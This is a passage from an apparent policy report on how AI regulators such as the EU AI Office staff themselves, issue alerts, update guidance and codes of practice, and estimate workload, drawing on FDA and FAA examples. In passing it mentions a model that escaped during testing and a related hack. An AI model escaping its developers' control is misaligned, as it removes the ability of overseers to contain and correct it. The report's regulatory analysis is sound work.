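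Some regulators are too small for either arrangement. Georgetown Law's *Working with Technologists* recommends that American state agencies without technologists ask their state's digital service team for help, or use flexible hiring rules to bring in experts from universities and other agencies.

### The Scientific Panel and its alerts

An outside panel gives a regulator access to people it could not hire full time. The Commission appointed 60 experts to the AI Act's Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026, almost a year after it opened the call for applications, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Members serve renewable two-year terms. Most work at universities, and their fields include model evaluation, cybersecurity and measuring computing power. The panel outnumbers the AI Office's evaluation unit, which had 36 staff in July by Stan's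 count, but its members have other jobs and so contribute far less than 60 full-time staff would.

The panel's most formal power is to issue a qualified alert. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it can do so when it has grounds to think that a GPAI model creates a specific risk for the EU as a whole or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The Commission can also decide that a model below this threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact.

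The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. Members can start preparing an alert at any time, but a majority of the whole panel, 31 of 60 members, must approve it. The panel then sends the alert, with its reasons, to the AI Office through a secure interface.

Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to respond, and it can ask for more information at any time before it decides. It can close the alert or use it as grounds to demand information, evaluate the model or ask the provider to take measures. If it chooses to act, it first informs the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). A lead expert from the panel, called a rapporteur, and two colleagues then advise the Commission on the measures.

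The panel can also ask for information without issuing an alert. If at least a third of the members agree, a rapporteur working on one of the panel's tasks can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider. The rapporteur has to show that the task is impossible without the documents, and only the few experts assigned to the task may read them. The AI Office again has two weeks to decide.

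Some of these rules could discourage alerts. The Commission pays members for tasks the AI Office requests, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative apparently aren't paid for it. They also need to persuade 30 colleagues, most of them in other countries. The AI Office has to give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but the regulation doesn't require reasons for closing an alert. However, the majority vote protects providers from one expert's hunch, and the AI Office would find it awkward to dismiss a warning backed by so many specialists.

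The European Commission's account of the panel's work up to late November includes the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic but no qualified alert. An alert about the July hack would have added little, because the AI Office already knew about it. The power to issue alerts matters more when the AI Office has overlooked a danger or is reluctant to pursue it. At its meeting on 23 November, the panel was still defining the scope of its first projects, on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

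### The AI Office's stocktaking

The AI Office also collects and filters information about the technology itself. On 16 November 2026 it presented a review of technological developments to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, covering AI capabilities, incidents, industrial applications and the automation of AI research and development (European Commission, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*). The AI Board discussed the same subjects two days later (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026). The AI Office's safety team had already briefed the Board on recent technology at its third meeting, according to minutes published by the European Commission.

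The Advisory Forum represents a much wider range of interests than the Scientific Panel. The Commission chose 174 of its members from more than 700 applicants. They come from industry, universities and civil society, and they serve alongside five permanent members, one of which is the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2026). At the November meeting, the forum's members also discussed whether the AI Office might want their advice on AI companions or AI agents.

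The degree to which AI research is automated belongs in a stocktaking, along with the capabilities of existing models and incidents involving them, because it is a clue to how quickly the next models will come. If AI systems do more of the work of developing their successors, new models could arrive even faster than they do now, and an office that plans its tests and guidance around today's release schedule would fall behind.

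The Commission's summaries of the two meetings list these topics but give no findings, so outsiders cannot compare the AI Office's view in November with what happens later. If the Office published even a short list of developments it expects within six months, outsiders could check which ones it got right and what it missed.

### Does scanning change decisions?

Counting the reports a regulator publishes is much easier than knowing whether they affected anything. In March 2023, FTC technologists and lawyers asked for public comments on cloud computing. They held a panel discussion in May, and in November they published what they had learned about software licensing, fees for moving data elsewhere, security and the links between cloud services and generative AI. The FTC staff report presents this as an example of what technologists can contribute. The inquiry presumably left the agency better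 informed, but the report's description of it ends with the themes of the comments rather than with a case or a new rule.

Outside advisers can have the same problem. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published in November 2026, came from the European Group on Ethics, which advises the Commission and can choose its own subjects. Its publication shows that the group was paying attention to AI, but the usefulness of the advice depends on what the Commission does with it.

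A regulator has acted on a warning only if an official decided something differently because of it. The Scientific Panel's contribution partly meets this standard, since its questions went into formal requests to two companies. But the hack was so widely reported that the AI Office would probably have questioned OpenAI anyway, so the panel more likely affected the quality of the questions than the decision to ask them.

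An accurate warning can also have no effect, as happened with the supervisors' memo about liquidity at Silicon Valley Bank. Those supervisors were monitoring a company rather than a technology, but warnings from a team that scans technology can be ineffective in the same way.

These cases are too few to show whether scanning works in general. A fair test would need a log of when staff first recorded each signal, when it became widely known and when the regulator first based a decision on it. Researchers could then estimate how much sooner the regulator acted than it would have by following the news. The log would also have to include false alarms, because otherwise an office could appear successful by flagging everything.

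Sceptics can reasonably object that scanning is mostly guesswork. Even AISI, which tests models before release, expected the Zero Energy range to hold much longer than it did. If specialists with that much access misjudge the speed of progress, regulators are unlikely to forecast it precisely.

Scanning can be worthwhile without precise forecasts if it shortens the regulator's reaction time. Suppose preparing for one possible development takes 10 staff-weeks, and only one in five developments turns out to matter. The regulator then spends 50 staff-weeks for every preparation it ends up using. That time is well spent if having a test or a legal opinion ready saves five months during a dangerous period, but not if it saves only a few days. More generally, preparing is worthwhile when the expected harm avoided (the probability that the development matters, times the weeks saved, times the harm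 avoided per week) exceeds the cost of preparing.

The Hugging Face hack was public in July, so learning of it sooner would have saved the AI Office very little time. The office could have saved more by working out in advance whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing, which Euronews still described as unsettled in October. That work would not have required predicting which company's model would escape, or when. A scanning team therefore needs some time from lawyers and policy officials as well as technologists, and a staffing estimate that counts only the people who read the research will be too low.

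## How do regulators keep their guidance up to date?

To clarify whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing, the European Commission could propose an amendment to the Act, explain its reading of the existing text in formal guidelines, or post an answer on its website within days. The quicker methods carry less legal weight, and only an amendment could remove the Act's exemption for testing. To keep guidance current, a regulator therefore first has to decide which kind of document each point belongs in.

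### From statutes to published answers

Regulators and legislatures have five main instruments, listed here from the hardest to change to the easiest.

| Instrument | Who can change it | Legal force | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Binding | Public debate and votes, often after a consultation |
| Delegated rule | A government body, within limits set by the statute | Binding | Usually compulsory; American agencies must generally publish a proposal and answer significant comments |
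| Code of practice | The regulator or the industry, sometimes with a parliamentary veto | Following it is one accepted way to comply | Depends on the statute |
| Formal guidance | The regulator | Normally none of its own | Often voluntary, or required by the regulator's own procedures |
| Published questions and answers | The regulator's staff | None | None |

The EU's AI Act took three years to pass but less than eight months to amend. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021 and the final text appeared in July 2024, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission proposed changes in November 2025 and negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. The Council, which represents national governments, had given final approval by 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined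 EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Legislators had a strong reason to hurry, because duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August and the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

The European Commission can change a threshold more easily when it is in guidelines than when it is in legislation. The EU AI Act sets the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change this by a delegated act, but it must first consult national experts, and the Parliament and Council then have at least three months to object. The Commission also uses a threshold of 10^23 FLOP to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. That threshold is in its guidelines, so it can change it without anyone else's consent.

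Codes of practice vary the most in how quickly they change. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom must recommend measures online platforms can take to protect users. A platform that follows them counts as complying, though it may choose other measures. Ofcom began consulting on its latest additions in June 2025. It submitted amendments to four codes, and one new code, to the government on 16 November 2026, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026). Parliament can still reject them. The process has already taken more than 16 months, over twice as long as the EU took to amend its statute. The order of the instruments is therefore only a guide to how quickly each can change, and in practice one may take longer.

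Regulators can also leave the detail to standards bodies, which may be slower still. The Commission asked Europe's standards organisations in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI systems. According to the European Parliament briefing, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026. Companies that follow such a standard are legally presumed to comply, a benefit the GPAI Code of Practice cannot give them. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for GPAI models.

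One of the quickest ways to update guidance is to publish answers to questions. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes how the AI Office has done this with questions collected from webinars and consultations. Such answers can appear as soon as a few officials agree on them, but they are also the easiest guidance to get wrong, since nobody outside the office has checked them.

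### An update from start to finish

An update begins with a trigger, such as a finding from horizon scanning, a court ruling, an amended statute or the same question from several companies. For example, if developers found a way to train broadly capable models with a tenth of the usual computation, someone at the AI Office would have to ask whether 10^23 FLOP was still a sensible threshold. That question can go unanswered for months if no named official is responsible for the document.

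The owner's first job is to review the evidence. When the Commission chose the figure in 2025, its staff estimated the computation used to train eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP (European Commission, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Repeating this exercise would require someone who can read technical documentation and notice when a published figure is implausible.

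The next step is a draft, preferably with the changed passages marked and a note on who would gain or lose duties. The Commission then consults on it. Its 2025 consultation, which ran from 22 April to 22 May, led to a significant change. According to Technology's Legal Edge, an earlier version set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final figure. The Commission explained in a footnote that several of its original example models came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it decided were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. Without the higher threshold, many more small developers would have had to work out whether they were exempt.

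Lawyers then check that the new text does not add duties that are not in the law or contradict the regulator's other documents. In the EU, translators also work on the text, because the Commission publishes its guidelines in 24 languages. The Commission presented a version to member states on 30 June 2025 and issued the final one on 18 July, 87 days after the consultation opened.

Each new version of the guidance should include a version number, the date it takes effect and a list of changes. The regulator also needs an archive of old versions, because an investigator reviewing a company's decision from last March has to know which guidance applied then. Finally, staff mark the old text as withdrawn and correct the other pages that refer to it. This step is easy to neglect because the new document is already out and the team has moved on to other work.

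### The FDA's two levels of guidance

Since 2000, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has had a binding regulation on how it writes its non-binding guidance. These "good guidance practices" sort documents by how much they change existing policy.

The FDA's Level 1 guidance covers first interpretations of a law, policy changes that are more than minor, complex scientific issues and highly controversial subjects. The FDA normally publishes a draft, invites comments and reviews them before issuing a final version. It can skip the draft when prior consultation is not feasible or appropriate, as it often did during the COVID-19 pandemic, but must take comments afterwards. Level 2 guidance describes existing practice or makes minor changes. The FDA can post it online and use it immediately, while still accepting comments.

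When the FDA revises a guidance document, the new version must identify the one it replaces. The agency publishes a yearly list of subjects on which it may write or revise guidance, reviews existing documents periodically, and lets anyone propose a change. Guidance does not bind companies, but FDA staff may depart from it only with a good reason and a supervisor's agreement.

Sorting changes this way saves staff time, since correcting a form does not require the same procedure as reinterpreting a statute. It also tempts officials to describe a significant change as minor. The system can still be slow. The FDA published a discussion paper on modifications to medical AI software in April 2019, draft guidance on plans for such changes in April 2023, and the final text in December 2024.

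That last document concerns "predetermined change control plans", an unusual way of handling fast-moving products. A manufacturer that significantly modifies an authorised medical device normally needs another FDA review. AI software may improve every time its maker retrains it on new data, so this procedure would either delay useful updates or overload reviewers with applications. In December 2022, Congress confirmed that the FDA could approve a plan for such changes along with the device.

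The plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will collect data, retrain the software and test each change, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed method and the results meet the agreed criteria. Changes outside the plan go through the ordinary procedure.

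Reviewing a manufacturer's planned changes in advance takes more work at the start and less later, so it saves time overall only if the manufacturer makes enough of those changes. This suits a device with one job, such as detecting fractures, because reviewers can specify in advance how accurate it must be after retraining. The developer of a frontier model often does not know what new abilities a larger training run will produce, so a plan that listed them would be mostly guesswork. A narrower plan could still be useful for frontier AI, such as one that specifies which tests a company must repeat when it changes a model's safeguards. Guidance on how to handle a change also tends to last longer than guidance that describes the current product.

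### Living clinical guidelines

Medical organisations have faced a similar problem with clinical guidelines for doctors. They traditionally revised a whole guideline every few years, by which time new trials might have made parts of it out of date. With a "living" guideline, a standing team searches for new evidence at short intervals and revises individual recommendations when the evidence justifies it. Australia's Stroke Foundation began maintaining its guidelines this way in 2018, and an Australian taskforce issued weekly updates on treating COVID-19 early in the pandemic.

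Teams usually reserve living status for questions that matter to patients, where the evidence is still uncertain and more studies are likely to appear soon. They can return a recommendation to ordinary review once the answer has settled. A regulator could similarly review different parts of a document on different schedules. A test for dangerous cyber ability might need checking every month, while the address for sending incident reports might not need checking for years.

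The method redistributes work more than it reduces it. Each revision is smaller, but researchers have to keep searching even in months when nothing changes, and an expert panel has to be available at short notice. A doctor can apply new advice to the next patient, whereas an AI developer may need months to rebuild its testing procedures and, unlike the doctor, may face a fine tied to the guidance. Regulators can therefore adopt frequent searches more easily than frequent publication.

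### How the EU revises its Code and guidelines

The GPAI Code of Practice describes how companies can meet their AI Act duties on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts drafted it with outside input. The first consultation drew 427 submissions, and a survey on the first draft drew another 354, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten months after the first consultation closed.

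The AI Office has committed to reviewing the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027 if the period runs from publication. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Office may also help update the Code earlier in response to new technology, changes in the risks or experience of applying the Act. It may propose a faster procedure for these updates.

A new version of the Code applies only to companies that agree to it. The AI Office will send companies the revised text and invite them to sign it, and a company can withdraw from the Code at any time. If some companies signed an update and others kept to the old text, the AI Office could have to monitor two versions at once, so it has a reason to make few formal revisions and to settle them with the larger developers first.

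In September 2026 the Commission's web page still had the July 2025 text of the Code. The page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. The signatories now meet in a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office and meant to help companies apply the Code consistently, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

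The Taskforce discusses questions that the Code leaves open. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office and the companies considered how information about a model's real-world use could supplement pre-release tests. They also examined "marginal-risk clauses", which let a company reconsider its safety approach when competitors release increasingly capable but possibly unsafe models. The AI Office stressed that companies should rely on these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Anyone who heard this view would now read the Code differently, even though its wording did not change.

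On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published a detailed interpretation of one commitment in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI), without changing the Code itself. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) addresses who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It covers four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that risk management works. It analyses the commitment's legal wording, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a checklist for companies.

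The AI Office can respond within months by explaining the Code instead of rewriting it, and companies don't have to sign again. But a compliance officer now has to read the Code, the guidelines, the published answers, the checklist and anything the Taskforce produces, and work out how much weight each one carries. A revised Code should eventually include those explanations, because otherwise the official text will become the least informative of these documents.

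Unlike the Code, the Commission's guidelines have no fixed review date. The Commission will review them "as soon as it becomes necessary" because of companies' experience, enforcement, court rulings or changes in technology and the market, and may then amend or withdraw them. It also treats 10^23 FLOP of training compute as only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model above that figure doesn't qualify if it can only transcribe speech, and one below it still qualifies if it can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission can therefore classify models correctly even when the figure is somewhat outdated, although officials have to spend time assessing each exception.

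### Fixed dates or events?

A review at fixed dates is easy to staff because managers know when they will need lawyers and technical experts. Companies also know when to expect a change, and someone has to reread even the documents that nobody has complained about. In a fast-moving sector, however, guidance can become outdated between reviews. GPT-6 Astra's successor came out 75 days after it, and at that pace one line of models would have nearly ten successors within a two-year review period.

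Reviews triggered by events can keep up better if someone recognises the event and has time to act on it. A busy office can easily postpone a promise to revise guidance "when necessary", because the promise has no deadline. The EU's earlier Code of Practice on Disinformation shows how slow revision can be. Online platforms adopted the code in 2018. The Commission assessed it and published guidance in May 2021 on how the platforms should strengthen it, as EUbusiness describes. The strengthened version followed in June 2022.

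A sensible compromise is to check guidance on fixed dates but revise it only when events require it. An official might spend a few hours each month checking whether anything in a document has become wrong, and record the result even if nothing has. The regulator would publish urgent corrections at once and could save lesser changes for one or two dates a year, so that companies did not have to check its website every day.

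An error is urgent if following the guidance could cause harm or make companies do needless, expensive work, such as running a cyber test that every leading model now passes. An outdated example in an otherwise correct paragraph can wait.

### How many hours does upkeep take?

A first estimate of the yearly work is

**upkeep hours = documents × revisions a year × hours per revision.**

Staff should calculate this separately for each kind of document and add the results, because a code and a web page take very different amounts of work. Counting the documents also takes some care, because the GPAI texts are not the only ones. According to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission planned further guidelines in 2026, including some on classifying high-risk systems and on transparency. It has also drafted a template for assessing an AI system's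 impact on fundamental rights.

This example uses assumed figures for an imaginary AI regulator. Each revision of its formal guidance takes 600 hours: 120 to review the evidence, 100 to draft, 200 to run the consultation and respond to it, 80 for legal clearance, and 100 for approval, translation checks and publication.

| Document type | Documents | Revisions a year | Hours per revision | Hours a year |
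|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | 1 | 0.5 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Formal guidance | 8 | 0.5 | 600 | 2,400 |
| Questions and answers | 4 | 6 | 40 | 960 |
| Total | | | | 5,360 |

If one full-time employee has 1,500 hours a year for this work after holidays, training and administration, the regulator needs about 3.6 FTEs. The result depends heavily on how often the formal guidance changes. Revising all eight documents twice a year instead of once every two years raises the total to 12,560 hours, or 8.4 FTEs. If the guidance were split into parts so that staff could revise only the affected sections, at 200 hours each time, the same schedule would take 6,160 hours, or 4.1 FTEs.

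The formula leaves out checks that don't lead to a revision. A five-hour check of each of the eight documents every month would add 480 hours a year, about a third of a post. The formula also uses a fixed number of hours for consultation, although a controversial draft attracts more replies. Reading the 781 submissions from the first two consultation rounds on the GPAI Code, at half an hour each, would have taken about 390 hours, not including any redrafting.

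Estimates of the staff time needed to keep guidance up to date should use recorded hours. Regulators do not always count this work. The FDA's staffing formula, for example, leaves guidance out. If nobody has set aside time for updates, the specialists who should make them will probably be busy with cases.

### Does frequent guidance make law without proper procedure?

Companies have a legitimate interest in stable guidance. Training a frontier model can take months, and a developer that planned its tests around one version of the guidance may have to repeat them for the next. Constant revision favours large companies, which have the staff to follow it. Lawyers also object that, by constantly issuing guidance, a regulator can end up making law without the votes, consultation and judicial scrutiny that lawmaking normally involves.

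In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), an American appeals court set aside Environmental Protection Agency guidance on how often factories and power plants should monitor their emissions. Agency officials had treated the guidance as if it were a rule. "Law is made, without notice and comment," the judges wrote. They based their decision on how officials used the document rather than on what the agency called it.

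The European guidelines are open to a similar complaint. The European Commission acknowledges that they do not bind companies and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But it also says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so few companies will want to risk a fine to challenge its interpretation in court.

Companies that decline to sign the voluntary Code have to explain how else they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) argues that visibly treating signatories and non-signatories differently would give companies a tangible incentive to sign, and names Meta as the most prominent company that has not. The European Commission justifies the extra requests on the grounds that the AI Office knows less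 about how non-signatories comply. That is reasonable, but the requests still burden companies that choose another method the law allows.

One approach is to put lasting principles in the statute and details that are likely to change in guidance. *From Principles to Rules* argues that specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. It therefore recommends starting with principles for frontier AI and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. This assumes that frontier developers can handle the uncertainty in the meantime, which is plausible for a company the size of Google but less so for a small firm that adapts someone else's model.

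This reply does not fully answer the lawyers' objection, because whoever decides what counts as "acceptable" risk makes the important choice. Principles protect against outdated statutes, but without other safeguards officials can reinterpret those principles too freely.

Transition periods make sudden rule changes fairer to companies. The EU gave companies until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission could not enforce the rules for GPAI models until August 2026. The guidelines also exempt developers of older models from retraining them where that is impossible or disproportionately difficult. The AI Office promised signatories of the Code that it would not treat incomplete implementation immediately after signing as a broken commitment. A two-year transition makes sense for paperwork and internal procedures, but it would be far too long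 for a requirement addressing a newly discovered danger, since most of the models concerned would have successors before the requirement took effect.

Consultation is the best answer to the complaint about procedure, and the tenfold change in the compute threshold shows that it can correct a mistake. A month-long consultation on a difficult text mostly reaches people whose job is to answer consultations. Consultation works better when companies can try a draft before they have to use it. According to Uuk, the AI Office is taking comments on the fundamental rights template until 15 January 2027 and invited organisations to test the draft themselves. The assessment is not required until 2 December 2027, so there should be time to revise the template and prepare to use it.

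These safeguards don't require the same procedure for every change. The case for consulting first is strongest when a revision extends the rules to more companies or adds requirements for those already covered, and weak when it corrects an error or removes a pointless test. In an emergency, a regulator can publish at once if it sets an expiry date and consults before making the change permanent.

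The FDA's regulation also bars the agency from using informal channels to announce new expectations to a broad public for the first time, and the same rule would suit the AI Office. Under it, the AI Office could still discuss marginal-risk clauses with the Signatory Taskforce, but it would have to put any new expectation from the meeting into published guidance, where Meta and everyone else who wasn't there could read it and object.

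## How do regulators calculate how many staff they need?

Regulators use four methods to set staff numbers. They can multiply the number of applications, inspections, meetings and pieces of guidance by the hours each takes, compare themselves with similar bodies, simulate the work process, or work back from a budget. They often mix these methods, so a figure that starts as an estimate of need can end up as an estimate of what the regulator can afford or recruit.

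### Four methods and their assumptions

A regulator using comparison finds a body that does roughly the same job and scales that body's headcount up or down. If a banking supervisor has 12 staff for each large bank, a new authority overseeing five large companies might ask for 60. The calculation is quick, and a new regulator with no records may have nothing better. It relies on the two bodies having similar duties and powers, and on the older one having the right number of staff, which nobody may ever have checked.

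The National Research Council's *Staffing Standards for Aviation Safety Inspectors* (2007) examined how eight American public bodies set their staffing, to see whether the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, could use one of their methods for its safety inspectors. The report concluded that the differences between the organisations far outweighed the similarities, and advised the FAA to build its own model.

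The workload method starts with workload drivers, which are countable sources of work such as applications or aircraft. Analysts multiply each driver by its unit effort, the average staff hours needed for one item:

**staff needed = total of (items × hours per item) ÷ hours in one FTE.**

The formula assumes that the drivers cover most of the work, that next year's items will take as long as past ones did, and that officials had enough time to do the past items properly. If inspectors have been rushing through ten-hour inspections in six hours, the formula treats six hours as the requirement.

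To simulate a work process, analysts list the steps in each job, how long each step may take, who can do it and how irregularly the work arrives. A computer then simulates many years with different numbers of staff and records the delays and unfinished work in each.

Simulation can reveal shortages that a yearly average does not show. Suppose a new safety rule requires 60 airlines to rewrite a manual, and an inspector needs 20 hours to check each one. The checks take 1,200 hours in total, which is less than one person's working year. But if every airline submits its manual in the same month, the regulator needs seven or eight inspectors, or some airlines must wait. Aviation companies described surges of this kind to the National Research Council committee. Simulation depends on analysts describing the process correctly, including which tasks officials drop when they are busy.

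The simplest method is to divide the staffing budget by the average cost of a post. A regulator with $6 million for salaries and related costs, and an average cost of $300,000 per post, can employ 20 people. This shows how many people the regulator needs only if whoever set the budget had already worked that out. Many of the people who spoke to the committee would not comment on the total number of FAA inspectors, apparently because they recognised that the budget determined it.

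### The FDA's Capacity Planning Adjustment

The FDA has one of the best-documented versions of the workload method. Companies pay fees that help fund the agency's reviews of their medicines, and in return the agency commits to deadlines. Its Capacity Planning Adjustment sets how much to add to those fees each year to pay for extra staff. According to the FDA's *Resource Capacity Planning and Modernized Time Reporting*, the agency first used the adjustment in setting fiscal year 2021 fees for new medicines and biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines), and extended it to generic drugs for 2024.

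An earlier formula had relied on the number of submissions instead of the hours they took. In 2007 the FDA added a factor for complexity, but later removed it because it did not work as intended. Eastern Research Group's *Evaluation of FDA Resource Capacity Planning for PDUFA, BsUFA and GDUFA* (2025) recounts this history and describes the current formula in detail. (The initials in the title stand for the laws behind the three fee programmes.)

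The FDA begins by forecasting how many submissions of each type will arrive in the next fiscal year. The types include applications for new drugs, changes to approved products, active trials of experimental drugs and meetings with companies. Its analysts first used machine learning, then switched to simpler statistical models, which were faster and made smaller errors. For each type, they try several models and compare the best with a plain three-year average.

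Analysts next calculate unit effort for each type of submission by dividing the hours that staff recorded over the last three fiscal years by the number of submissions. Staff now record their time all year, up from eight weeks a year previously. Analysts then multiply unit effort by the forecast number of submissions to get the expected hours, and divide by 2,080 (52 weeks of 40 hours) to convert them into FTEs. Staff don't spend all 2,080 hours on reviews, so the FDA adds an allowance for the training, leave and administration that go with review work.

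The FDA then subtracts its current staff, adjusted for funded vacancies, planned hiring and expected departures, to get the number of additional FTEs that the forecast workload requires.

Managers decide how much of this gap the fees should cover, a step the FDA calls the managerial adjustment. They consider how accurate recent forecasts were, whether an increase in work looks temporary, and whether existing money could pay for some of the posts. The FDA's drug centre also caps hiring at its largest annual net gain in staff over the previous five years. Finally, the FDA multiplies the number of remaining posts by the full cost of one FTE.

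In a hypothetical example, an office received 45 applications in each of the last three years. The applications took an average of 1,100 hours each in the first year, 1,200 in the second and 1,300 in the third, so the unit effort is 1,200 hours per application.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 50 × 1,200 hours | 60,000 hours |
| Changes to approved products | 400 × 65 hours | 26,000 hours |
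| Meetings | 200 × 90 hours | 18,000 hours |
| Staff for review work | 104,000 ÷ 2,080 | 50 FTEs |
| Adding 20% for training, leave and administration | 50 × 1.2 | 60 FTEs |
| Subtracting available staff | 60 − 52 | 8 FTEs |
| Subtracting posts that existing money can cover | 8 − 2 | 6 FTEs |
| Applying a hiring cap of 4 | | 4 FTEs |
| Addition to fees | 4 × $300,000 | $1.2 million |

The office calculates that it needs eight more people. It will fund four by charging companies and can pay for another two from existing money if it can recruit them. That would still leave it two people short, so reviews will take longer or staff will spend less time on each one.

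The three-year average also doesn't reflect that applications have been taking 100 hours longer each year. If that continues, next year's 50 applications will take 1,400 hours each, which adds 10,000 hours to the forecast, or almost five FTEs before the allowance.

### What managers did with the results

Every year, FDA managers have cut the formula's overall result, sometimes drastically. These figures combine the FDA's centres for drugs and for biological products.

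| Fiscal year | New medicines: extra FTEs from the formula | New medicines: after managers' changes | Biosimilars: extra FTEs from the formula | Biosimilars: after managers' changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 327.9 | 42 | 26.5 | 0 |
| 2022 | 235.1 | 85 | 17.4 | 0 |
| 2023 | 160.4 | 37 | 16 | 0 |
| 2024 | 113.7 | 72 | 9 | 0 |

In 2024, managers reduced the staffing figure for generic drugs from 34.6 full-time equivalents (FTEs) to 25. Eastern Research Group says the managerial adjustment has never increased the figure, although its data include one trivial exception, in which a centre rounded 9.4 posts up to 10. Adding up the cuts across years would exaggerate them, because a post that the FDA did not fund in one year can be counted again the next year.

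Managers had some good reason to make these reductions, since charging companies for people the agency cannot recruit would be hard to defend. Where the table shows a zero, the FDA may still have hired people with other money. The hiring cap is a more questionable guide to need, because an agency that has had little money for new posts will have had small net gains in staff, and those gains then limit how many posts it can ask for. The cap cannot explain the largest cut, from 265.5 FTEs to 13 at the drug centre in 2021, because the centre introduced the cap two years later.

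The FDA publishes both the formula's result and the final adjustment, so outsiders can see the difference. Eastern Research Group suggested that the FDA also publish how much each consideration changed the total. Readers could then distinguish posts the FDA did not need from posts it needed but could not fill.

### How accurate is the formula?

The FDA had promised to commission an outside evaluation of the formula, and the consultancy Eastern Research Group delivered it in September 2025. The consultants interviewed staff, read internal documents and analysed data from fiscal years 2021 to 2025. They rated the formula "High" or "Very High" on all nine of their criteria, which included accuracy, stability and transparency. They counted a forecast as accurate if it fell within 10% of the actual value.

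The report's summary puts the staffing forecasts for all three fee programmes within 10% every year. Its detailed results contradict this for biosimilars.

| Difference between forecast and actual FTEs | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New medicines | +2.2% | +9.6% | −1.8% | −4.7% |
| Biosimilars | No analysis | No analysis | −17.6% | −24.3% |
| Generic drugs | Not yet in use | Not yet in use | Not yet in use | −5.8% |

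In 2024, actual biosimilar staffing was about 32% higher than the forecast. The consultants attributed the error to the small number of submissions and the lack of historical data, not to the method. Percentage errors do vary more when the numbers are small, and the FDA also underestimated the volume of submissions that year by 21.6%. But in 2023 it overestimated the volume by only 2.2% and still underestimated staffing by 17.6%. Submissions must have taken longer on average than the formula assumed, either because each type had become more demanding or because a larger share were of the demanding types. Hours spent on biosimilar applications had risen from about 43,000 to 64,000 in a year.

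The totals for new medicines also include larger errors that partly cancelled out. In 2023 the forecast for the biological products centre was 15.6% too low, while the forecast for the drug centre was slightly too high. A surplus in one centre does not help the other unless staff can move between them.

The consultants took their "actual" values from the FDA's own annual comparisons of forecasts with results. These values measure the staff time spent on reviews, which is not necessarily the time the reviews needed. If an office needs 100 people but has only 80, its staff record 80 people's worth of hours every year, and the formula uses those hours to predict 80 for the following year. The forecast then matches the "actual" value exactly, even though the office is 20 people short.

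Unpaid overtime would distort the records further. Many FAA inspectors told the National Research Council committee that they worked "off the clock". If FDA reviewers do the same and don't record those hours, the formula will underestimate the work. Eastern Research Group's evaluation contains no evidence of this, but comparing timesheets with forecasts would not reveal unrecorded hours.

The evaluation therefore supports only the conclusion that the FDA can predict fairly well how many hours its staff will spend on new medicines and generic drugs. It doesn't show whether the FDA had enough staff, because none of the nine criteria measures whether reviews were on time or done well. Measuring whether reviews met their deadlines would help, but reviewers can meet a deadline by checking less, so the FDA would also need to have experienced reviewers repeat a sample of old reviews and look for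 missed problems.

### The work that the formula leaves out

By law, the formula covers only work on submissions and related support. Staff spent between 25% and 42% of all hours in the fee programmes directly on submissions. In 2024 the drug centre spent about 7 million hours on its programme for new medicines, of which 2.7 million counted as direct work. The rest included leave, administration, training, research, and policy and guidance. The FDA adds back some of the leave, training and administration through its allowance, but excludes guidance and policy.

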